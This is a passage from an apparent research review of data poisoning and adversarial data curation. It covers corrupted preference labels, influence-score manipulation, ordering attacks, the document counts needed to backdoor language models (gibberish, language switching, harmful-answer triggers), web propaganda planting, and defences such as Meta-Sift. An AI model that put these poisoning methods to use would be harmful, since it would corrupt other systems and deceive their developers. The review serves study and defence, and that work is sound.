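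Ren and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the rule, can work out which partner the developer will use, and chooses records by their combined rank. For insecure code, the rule still selected no poison, even when the attacker could choose from 32 versions of each record. For false facts, the attacker raised the enrichment factor under the combined rule from 0.44 to 0.56, in a pool where DEITA alone had a factor of 1.64.

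This attacker could only choose among records written without the combined rule in mind. An attacker who wrote new records to satisfy both selectors might do better, but Ren and colleagues did not test this. They also measured only selection here and trained no models on the selected records. In all of these tests, the attacker could not manipulate the influence scores. One who could would not need records that would rank highly without manipulation. The pools held a few thousand records from known sources, a much smaller problem than filtering the web.

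## Manipulating the judgements that guide selection

In adversarial curation, an attacker corrupts the judgements that guide selection. The attacker can target the preferences people express, the scores that measure an example's value, or the order in which examples reach the model.

### Retraining on the outputs that users choose

Some image generators show users several pictures and let them pick one. The developer can then train the next version of the model on the pictures users picked. Researchers call this a self-consuming loop because the model trains on its own outputs. Since users select the training data, anyone with an account can influence the selection.

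Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied what happens when some users choose dishonestly. Their attacker is a rival company that learns people's real preferences from its own customers, then hires people to make misleading choices on the other company's platform. The attacker cannot change the pictures or the training code.

In their model, the platform shows each user *K* outputs from the current model, whose distribution is *p*_t. A reward *r*(*x*) measures how much honest users like an output, and an honest user picks *x*_k with probability

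$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

A share φ of the users are malicious and choose in the same way, but by a different reward, *r̃*. If the platform trains only on the chosen outputs and *K* is large, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}+\varphi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

The bracket is the factor by which an output's share changes in one round. Suppose half of the model's pictures show cats and half show dogs. For honest users, *e*^r is 3 for cats and 1 for dogs, and for malicious users these values are reversed. If everyone were honest, cats would rise from 50% to 75%. If 20% of users are malicious, the bracket for cats is 0.8 × 3/2 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 1.3, so cats rise to only 65%.

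The model moves towards true preferences when the average of *e*^r increases. The update rule gives the change in one round as

$$(1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]}+\varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r},e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

where all the averages are over the current model's outputs. The variance term is never negative. If malicious users tend to favour outputs that honest users also like, the covariance is positive too and the average keeps rising. If they favour outputs that honest users dislike, the covariance is negative and may outweigh the variance. Wei and Zhang derive bounds from the same two quantities for a finite *K*, and conclude that a negative covariance removes the guarantee that the model will converge to what users want.

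The attacker can still fail without that guarantee. In the example, malicious users want the opposite of what honest users want, but if they make up 20% of users, the model eventually produces only cats. It continues to produce dogs only if the malicious share exceeds 25%. At 30%, its output settles at 90% cats.

### Flipping one preference in five

Wei and Zhang tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with simulated users who ranked the ten classes in numerical order, liking aeroplanes most and trucks least. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, and a reward model selected 25,000 of them for the next round of training. The reward model had been trained on pairs of pictures, with each pair labelled to show which picture users preferred. The attacker reversed the labels on 20% of the pairs.

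When no labels were reversed, the generator produced more and more aeroplanes. When the attacker chose which labels to reverse, it produced mostly the least popular classes, such as horses and ships, and the average reward kept falling. The same attack on CIFAR-100 moved the generator towards unpopular classes. Reversing random labels had less consistent effects. The average reward fluctuated in one run, rose in the later rounds of another and gradually fell in a third.

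Reversing 20% of the labels did more damage here than 20% of the users could do in the cats-and-dogs example. One reason is that the attacker picked the labels that would mislead the reward model most. Another is that the same model made every selection, so the corrupted labels could affect all 25,000 pictures instead of a fifth.

The damage also built up over time. Rewards ran from 1 to 10, and an even mix of the classes would average 5.5. After one round, the average was 6.36 with honest labels and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. One round of the attack therefore cancelled most of the benefit of curation, and later rounds pushed the generator towards pictures that users disliked. The pictures stayed recognisable, so checking image quality would not have revealed the attack.

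Earlier researchers had proposed stabilising self-consuming loops by adding real data in every round. When Wei and Zhang tried this, the mix of classes moved back towards that of the real data, but not towards what users preferred, because real data limits how far any users, honest or malicious, can move the model. In the cats-and-dogs example, suppose half of the training data in each round is real and contains equal numbers of cats and dogs. If 80% of users are malicious, cats settle at about 38% instead of disappearing. If only 20% are malicious, cats settle at about 62% instead of taking over, and they reach only 68% even if every user is honest.

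Filtering out unusual preferences has a similar drawback. Wei and Zhang warn that it could remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. It might also miss the attack, because the attacker they study avoids changes that would make its reward model look very different from an honest one.

### Manipulating influence scores

A developer who selects data by influence needs a model to compute the scores, and whoever trains that model can affect them. LESS compares the gradients of a record and a target question. An older measure, the influence function, also accounts for the curvature of the model's error:

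$$I(z,z')=-\nabla\ell(z';\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. The result estimates how the error on a test example *z*′ would change if the training example *z* had slightly more weight in training. A helpful example lowers the error and gets a negative value, so a developer can flip the sign to rank helpful examples first. Developers can also use influence scores to decide how much to pay each data supplier, which gives suppliers a reason to manipulate the scores.

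*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies an attacker who trains the scoring model and secretly works with a data supplier. The attacker looks for a different model that has similar accuracy but ranks the supplier's examples higher, and leaves the data, the test set and the scoring formula untouched.

They used linear classifiers built on a pretrained image network, and tried to move each of 50 randomly chosen training examples to the top of the ranking. When they limited the loss in accuracy to 3 percentage points, they succeeded with 64% of the examples on CIFAR-10, 74% on Caltech-101 (object photographs) and 88% on Oxford-IIIT Pet (pet photographs). With no limit, they succeeded with 85% to 94%, and accuracy fell by 3.8 to 5.7 points. Someone who sees only the manipulated model would have trouble noticing such losses, because they would have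 no unmanipulated model to compare it with.

In another test, Yadav and colleagues manipulated influence scores without changing the model's accuracy. They multiplied all the weights of a logistic regression model by the same positive number. This changes the model's confidence and its influence scores but not its predictions, because the model picks a class by the sign of a weighted sum. They then gave the scores to a procedure that reweights training data to make a second model fairer. The manipulation changed the second model's demographic parity gap, a measure of how differently it treats two groups, by as much as 16%.

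An attacker could report false scores, but Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor could catch this with a modest number of test examples, because honest scores follow a known mathematical structure. They also prove that, for logistic regression and any target rank, some datasets contain an example that no model can raise to that rank. This limit protects only some examples, and they found that examples already near either end of the ranking were the easiest to move.

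As remedies, they suggest requiring a cryptographic proof that the attacker trained the model honestly, or checking that the model minimises the training error, as the influence formula assumes. This check should catch a model with rescaled weights, since rescaling moves them away from the minimum.

Suppliers can also raise their own scores without controlling the model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) let a supplier slightly alter its own genuine examples but not their labels. The supplier either knew what kind of data and training method the developer used, or could query an earlier version of the model. For each test example, the researchers measured the supplier's share of the 100 most influential training examples. This share determined the supplier's pay.

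The changes raised the supplier's share to between 1.9 and 6.4 times its original size. The largest increase was on handwritten digits, where a supplier of 100 of the 11,000 training examples raised its share from 0.98% to 6.31%. On CIFAR-10, a supplier that could query the model raised its share from 0.95% to 1.76%. Random changes of the same size raised it to 1.25%, so carefully chosen changes may account for only part of that increase. Wang and colleagues explain that many attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores, which the supplier can exploit by making its examples slightly unusual.

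### Attribution in distributed training

In distributed training, a server sends the current model to several clients, each client trains it on its own private data, and the server averages the updates they send back. The server cannot inspect the data, so it may use attribution scores to decide which clients to pay or keep.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (May 2026) tested in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* whether one client out of ten could raise its own score. The server scored clients by the federated Shapley value, which measures how much a client's update improves the model when combined with updates from different groups of other clients. The attacker controlled only its own training and added a small amount of synthetic data, mostly from classes that were rare or missing in its real data. In the main tests, the attacker was the client that ranked last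 without the attack.

| Dataset | Network | Attacker's share, no attack | Attacker's share, attack | Rank after attack | Change in model accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.5% | 16.8% | 2 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 6 | +7.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.0% | 11.6% | 4 | −1.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6 | −0.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | WRN-28-10 | 0.0% | 8.9% | 7 | −4.4 |
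| Fashion-MNIST | VGG16 | 0.0% | 10.7% | 5 | −3.6 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 6 | −2.9 |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 7 | +2.1 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 6 | −2.4 |

The attacker rose at least three places in the client ranking in every test, which could keep it in a system that drops the lowest-ranked clients. Gao and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as stable, although it fell by as much as 4.4 points and rose by as much as 7.1. A server operator would not know about either change without an attack-free run to compare with.

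The increases in accuracy also make it less clear that the scores were wrong. If the synthetic data helped the model learn classes it had seen too rarely, the client may have deserved part of its higher score. This seems most likely on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, where accuracy rose by 7.1 points under the attack.

Gao and colleagues also tested a defence in which the server discards updates that differ too much from the rest. Its precision and recall were at most 2% in each of three set-ups, while picking one client at random each round would have given 10%. The defence failed because the attacker's updates closely resembled honest ones.

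### Changing only the order

In the limiting case of adversarial curation, the attacker changes only the order in which the model trains on the examples, not the examples or their labels. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who controls part of the system that delivers the data, such as the storage software or the code that draws random samples.

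Order matters because developers usually train with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each small batch of examples. Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards the value that the example favours. An example that favours 0 followed by one that favours 1 leaves the parameter at 0.5. The reverse order leaves it at 0.25. For *N* batches and a step size η, Shumailov and colleagues write the result of one epoch as

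$$\theta_{N+1}=\theta_1-\eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1)+\eta^{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^{2}L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)+\dots$$

where *L*_j is the error on batch *j*. The single sum is the same in any order, but the double sum pairs each batch with the batches before it. Training normally relies on random order to keep these effects from building up in a harmful direction.

The attacker in these experiments could not see the developer's model, so it trained a smaller model on the developer's data as it passed through and used that model's errors to choose the order. The table gives the range of test accuracy over four ways of ordering the data. AG News is a set of news articles labelled by topic.

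| Dataset | Normal training | Whole batches reordered | Examples regrouped into new batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on the news classifier. The table's figures greatly understate the damage from regrouping examples, because they come from the best epoch of each run. For the regrouped data, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only observing. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did little better than guessing.

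Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor without any poisoned examples. The attacker chose genuine images for each batch so that their combined effect on the model resembled that of a poisoned batch. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 91% when the attacker had access to the model and 68% when it did not, compared with 99% for an ordinary backdoor using altered images. The results varied considerably, with reported spreads of 13 and 19 percentage points.

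*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) tested an attacker who knows the model but arranges only a few examples at the start of training. Placing 100 chosen images first, out of 60,000 handwritten digits, lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Each result comes from a single run, and placing 50 images first did less harm than placing 20, so some of these small differences may be due to chance. Adding 200 synthetic images to a shuffled training set lowered accuracy much further, to about 86–88% in most tests.

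Formal guarantees against poisoning may not cover changes to the order of training examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for example, considers attackers who alter or replace a limited number of examples, but assumes that the order stays fixed.

### Why inspecting single examples is not enough

If an attacker only influenced which examples the selector chose from a clean pool, even a perfect test for added or altered examples would flag nothing. A genuine photograph of a horse is identical whether an uncorrupted or a corrupted reward model selected it. The attack changes how often or when each kind of example appears, and inspecting examples individually cannot reveal either change.

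The developer has to check the selection as a whole against something the attacker does not control. This is simplest for the order of training examples. The developer can draw a random order, record it and check that the right examples arrive in that order, as long as the attacker controls neither the draw nor the check. For influence scores, the developer can train its own scoring model and compare the rankings, but this requires a second training run.

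Preferences are harder to check, because honest curation also changes the mix of examples. If a generator starts producing more horses, the cause may be its users' tastes rather than an attack. The developer could ask trusted people to judge a random sample of the pairs. If an attacker had reversed 20% of the labels, about 20 of every 100 sampled pairs would be mislabelled. But honest people also disagree about pictures, so the developer would need to know how much disagreement to expect without an attack.

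## How much poison survives selection and how much is enough

Selection can reduce the number of poisoned examples that reach a model while increasing their share of its training set. Suppose a pool of 10,000 records contains 100 poisoned ones, and a selector keeps 1,000 records, including 50 of the poisoned ones. The count has halved, but the share has risen from 1% to 5%. The enrichment factor of 5 describes only the change in share. Selection cannot raise the count above the number in the pool unless the developer repeats records.

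Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested a harmless version of this in *Gaperon*, the technical report on a family of French and English language models. They planted 35 questions from standard tests, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and ranked all 100,000 documents with several quality classifiers. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline placed all 25 questions from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that 5% would keep all 25 questions among 5,000 documents, raising their share from 0.025% to 0.5%. A random selection of 5,000 documents would contain one or two of them.

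### A near-constant count

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

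The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, were enough both for the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the standard training data, and for the largest, where they made up 0.00016%.

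Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. They added it partway through the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% produced similar attack success rates once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. However, poison packed densely into a few training batches took more examples to work. When whole batches consisted of poison, the attack needed about four of them, or roughly 4,100 examples. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and dense packing provides fewer updates per example.

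In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

These models were trained on much less text than many current ones. Godey and colleagues planted language-switching backdoors in models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The backdoors worked on 89.6% to 99.3% of test documents, so diluting poison across trillions of tokens does not necessarily make it harmless. But Godey and colleagues used 25,600 poisoned documents for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and did not test smaller numbers.

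Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the 250-document study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and in a small test, the pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic version of the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so it is unclear from their study whether such backdoors would survive it.

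### How much planted text reaches the training set

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so no selector had a chance to remove them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted web text would get that far. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

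$$P(\text{included})=\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page accepts outside text}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text is extracted}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}}\approx 0.13\%$$

Of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, 3.4% had sections where visitors could post text. Graf and colleagues replaced visitors' text with planted text in saved copies of pages, then ran a program that extracts text from web pages. The planted text remained in the extracted text in 71.9% of cases.

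They then applied the filters from the *Olmo 3* pipeline. Of the pages, 28.8% passed the rules about length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filters, and 47.1% of what remained passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed overall. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

The filters evaluated whole pages, and the planted text averaged only 37.5 words, so whether a page passed depended mostly on its other content. Pages with their original visitors' text passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. Once planted text was on a page, it survived about 4% of the time. The early filters passed about 12% of these pages, compared with about 15% of all documents in *Olmo 3*, so there is no clear sign that those filters increased these pages' share of the data.

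The 0.13% estimate is probably too high. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real websites, and they acknowledge that some sites may block automated posts. In a related count, fewer than a quarter of pages with visitors' text let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. The estimate also comes from a single pipeline, and other developers' crawlers and filters could remove more or less.

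Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker could get 250 poisoned pages into the training set by trying between 100,000 and 1 million pages, even though each page has a low probability of being selected. But they take the figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and totaled 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues' planted text averaged 37.5 words, so 250 pages would contain fewer than 10,000 words of poison.

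Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters.

| Planted content | Pages on which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Instructions repeated after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| The harmful answers themselves | 70.0% |
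| Claims that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

If the gibberish documents in the 250-document study survived at the same rate as random characters, only about three would remain. Rewriting also removed most of the triggers for harmful answers, and an example cannot teach a backdoor without its trigger. But rewriting left about two-thirds of the ordinary-looking claims in place, and those need no trigger.

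### The effect before and after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues trained models on claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a new statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so between 51% and 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, by its share of the training tokens.

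| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

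At the lowest rate, poison affected the larger models more. But each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same rate a larger model trained on more poison. Most of the difference disappears when the amount of poison is equal. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, their scores rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

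This fits a near-constant count, although the match is not always so close. For example, the 150-million-parameter model was trained on about 600,000 poisoned tokens at a poisoning rate of 0.01% and shifted by 16.0 points, while the largest model was trained on about 520,000 at 0.001% and shifted by 11.2 points.

Instruction tuning on clean data removed much of the poison's effect, especially in the larger models. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift and the largest about 14%. The remaining shifts of one to four points are hard to interpret because the clean models' scores ranged from 51.3% to 56.5% after tuning. An amount of poison that clearly affects a model after pretraining may therefore have little effect on the assistant that people use.

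### When clean data strengthens poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data made a backdoor much stronger, so the number of poisoned examples alone doesn't determine a backdoor's strength.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B that was instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but each request included a particular name, the trigger. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists without the trigger, it answered in German on 72.0% of test questions that included the name and on none that did not.

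Longer training did not explain the difference. The model gave no German answers when it trained on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps. When it trained on twenty times as many poisoned examples, again without clean data, at most 4.0% of its answers were in German.

Clarke and colleagues also kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. In a case like this, a selector could strengthen the backdoor by raising the poisoned share from 5% to 30%, but could weaken it by raising the share further.

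Their explanation is that a model trained only on poison cannot tell whether the unwanted behaviour goes with the trigger or with the task. Clean examples of the same task show that it goes with the trigger. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%.

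Once there are enough clean examples, the last term almost disappears and *L* depends almost entirely on *n*_p. This could reconcile the result with a near-constant count. In pretraining, a model sees plenty of ordinary text without the trigger, so more clean data may add little contrast. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets also paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. Neither study tested this explanation.

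The minimum number of poisoned examples varied. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 alongside 100,000 clean examples. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, needed a few thousand in a training set of 30,000, and about 50,000 with no clean data.

At the lowest poisoned shares, adding clean data weakened the poison once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. This doesn't match the pretraining result, where 250 poisoned documents worked on a model trained on only about one of them per billion tokens. The two studies used different kinds of poison and different stages of training, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

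The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks when given a special instruction. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when given that instruction. The rate was 15.7% when clean answers to similar tasks made up 80% of the data, 9.7% with general instructions from Alpaca, and 6.0% with mathematics problems.

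A developer who tests a supplier's records separately could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once they are mixed with other data. It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. The experiments used a small image classifier and two small language models. The language models were mostly fine-tuned with a method that trains only a small set of added weights. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, the backdoor usually appeared and then vanished in later epochs. They did not test pretraining.

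### Damage to ordinary performance

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a model's ordinary performance rather than whether it plants a backdoor. They measured the model's perplexity on clean text and found that its increase roughly follows a power law, *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoning rate. The exponent *a* depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

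They first proved that if the training error changes smoothly with the poisoning rate ε near a well-defined optimum, the damage should usually grow as ε², so doubling the rate would quadruple the damage. To explain other exponents, they analysed a simplified regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. The model limits the influence of extreme examples at a threshold τ. Raising τ keeps more of the useful information but also gives poison more influence.

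The best threshold depends on how much clean data there is for each feature the model has to learn. If there is little, a single poisoned example can badly distort a feature, and a higher poisoning rate means more distorted features. The expected damage has the form

$$K\tau^{-q}+C\varepsilon\tau^{2}$$

where *q* is larger when extreme examples are rarer, and *K* and *C* are constants. Balancing the two terms gives damage proportional to ε^{q/(q+2)}. If every feature has plenty of data, each one gets some poison, but clean examples dilute it. The damage is then proportional to

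$$\big(A\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\varepsilon\tau\big)^{2}$$

with constants *A* and *B*, and the best threshold makes it grow as ε^{2−2/q}. For *q* = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 1% would multiply the damage by about 3.2 when data is scarce and by 10 when it is plentiful.

In this theory, damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, ε. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the dataset grows, ε falls and the predicted damage shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with backdoors needing a near-constant number of poisoned documents, because a few hundred could teach a model to respond to a rare phrase without noticeably changing how it predicts ordinary text. The exact results apply only to the simplified model, and Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis.

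### What this means for the pool of 1,000,000 documents

In the earlier example, 1,000 planted documents formed the smallest of 100 clusters. The sampling rule and the budget determine how many of them reach the training set. The table assumes that the other clusters make up the shortfall when the planted cluster runs out of documents.

| Budget | Sampling rule | Poisoned documents kept | Poisoning rate in the subset |
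|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Proportional | 50 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | Equal quotas | 500 | 1% |
| 250,000 | Proportional | 250 | 0.1% |
| 250,000 | Equal quotas | 1,000 | 0.4% |

Under equal quotas, the larger budget doubles the number of poisoned documents but cuts their share by more than half. The count matters most for backdoors, while the share matters for overall quality. Proportional sampling keeps the share at 0.1%, but the count still grows with the budget.

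The pretraining study, in which 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, does not show that 50 would be safe or 500 dangerous in a subset of 50,000. If the documents in the subset were as long as the study's poisoned ones, the subset would contain about 84 million tokens, while the study's smallest training set had 6 billion. Poison also made up far less than 0.1% of that training set, whereas 50 documents would be 0.1% of the subset.

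The 50,000-document subset is closer in size to a fine-tuning set, where Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples and Gemma needed thousands. Those numbers are for one unusual kind of poison, and teaching a different behaviour could take fewer examples or many more. ClusterClip's five passes could turn 50 poisoned documents into 250 exposures, but the pretraining study does not show whether repeated documents work as well as new ones.

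## Sifting a clean subset from a poisoned pool

Nobody knows in general how many poisoned examples are safe to train on, so some defences look for a subset of the pool with no poison, or too little to matter. This is easier than finding every poisoned example, because the developer can discard some clean examples along with the poisoned ones. Some of these defences train the model on the subset they keep, while others need only a small clean set to compare the rest of the data with.

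### How clean a reference set has to be

Many defences against poisoning start from a small reference set of examples that the developer knows to be clean. A developer whose whole pool comes from the web or outside suppliers may not have one. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five such defences with poisoned examples in the reference set.

| Defence | Purpose | Poison in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with poison |
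|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Finds 99.95% of them | Finds 3.11% |
| MNTD | Recognise models trained on poison | 10 of 1,000 | Score of 99.92 (chance is 50) | Score of 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor from a model | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor from a model | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate 12.58% | 81.82% |
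| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy 91.18% | 81.84% |

Only the I-BAU test used less than 1% poison, although Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as a dramatic loss of performance below that level. Two other tests used exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse had 3%, and MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy only when a fifth of its reference set was mislabelled. The frequency detector was still strikingly sensitive, since a single poisoned image made it perform far worse than deleting images at random.

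### Inspection by people and by automated tools

In the same study, the researchers tested whether people could pick out a clean set by eye. They recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned by one of 16 attacks. Three people per attack judged whether each image looked clean and matched its label.

The people flagging images missed 8.3% of the poisoned ones when the attacker had changed only the labels, 10.8% when the attacker had changed both labels and images, and more than 86% when the attacker had changed only the images. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. Someone flagging images at random at that rate would have missed about 91% of the poisoned ones.

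Even at the better error rates, the reference set would not be clean enough. Someone who missed 10.8% of 100 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 9.13% of 900 clean ones would approve about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones. A random sample of 100 approved images would contain at least one poisoned image about three times in four, and one was enough to defeat the frequency detector. People may do better with larger images, since those in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide.

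The automated tools in the study looked for outliers. For example, one measured each image's distance from the average of its class, and another used the model's error on each image early in training. For each of 12 attacks, each of the five tools chose the 1,000 images that looked safest, 100 from each class. Only one of the 60 resulting sets contained no poison, and 25 had an enrichment factor above 1, which is worse than random selection. At least one of the published values must be a mistake, because it amounts to an enrichment factor of 7.3 in a pool where 20% of the images were poisoned, which limits the factor to 5.

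### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues built their own method, Meta-Sift, on the idea that a model trained only on the clean part of a pool should make large errors on the poisoned part, whatever the attacker changed. The developer therefore looks for the split that makes these errors largest. For a pool *T*, the part to keep is

$$B^{*}=\underset{B\subset T}{\arg\max}\sum_{z\in T\setminus B}\ell(z;\theta^{B}),\qquad \theta^{B}=\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\sum_{z\in B}\ell(z;\theta)$$

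where θ^B is the model trained on *B* and ℓ is its error on an example. *B* must contain equally many examples from each class and at least half of the pool. The second condition matters because a model trained only on poison would also do badly on clean examples. Without the condition, the formula could pick the wrong side of the split.

Nobody can try every split, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights as it trains:

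1. Train an image classifier on the whole pool for one epoch, counting every image equally.
2. Take a batch of images and make a trial update of the classifier. A small second network sets each image's weight in this update from the classifier's error on that image.
3. Adjust the second network so that images on which the trial classifier still makes large errors get lower weights.
4. Update the classifier properly with the new weights, then take the next batch, until the whole pool has gone through once.
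5. Repeat all of this with different random seeds, five times in the main experiments.
6. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur every image, average the weights it gets from the five pairs of networks, and keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

The random changes in the last step favour images that keep a high weight however the developer alters them.

When Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, none was poisoned under any of the 12 attacks, even when 40% of the pool or of the attacked class was poison. Its selections were also clean in tests with traffic signs, faces of public figures and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Sifting CIFAR-10 took about 500 seconds, compared with 5,411 for an ordinary training run. The method stopped working when poison reached 50%, as its main assumption implies. Poison then made up 12% to 32% of the images it selected from the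 attacked classes.

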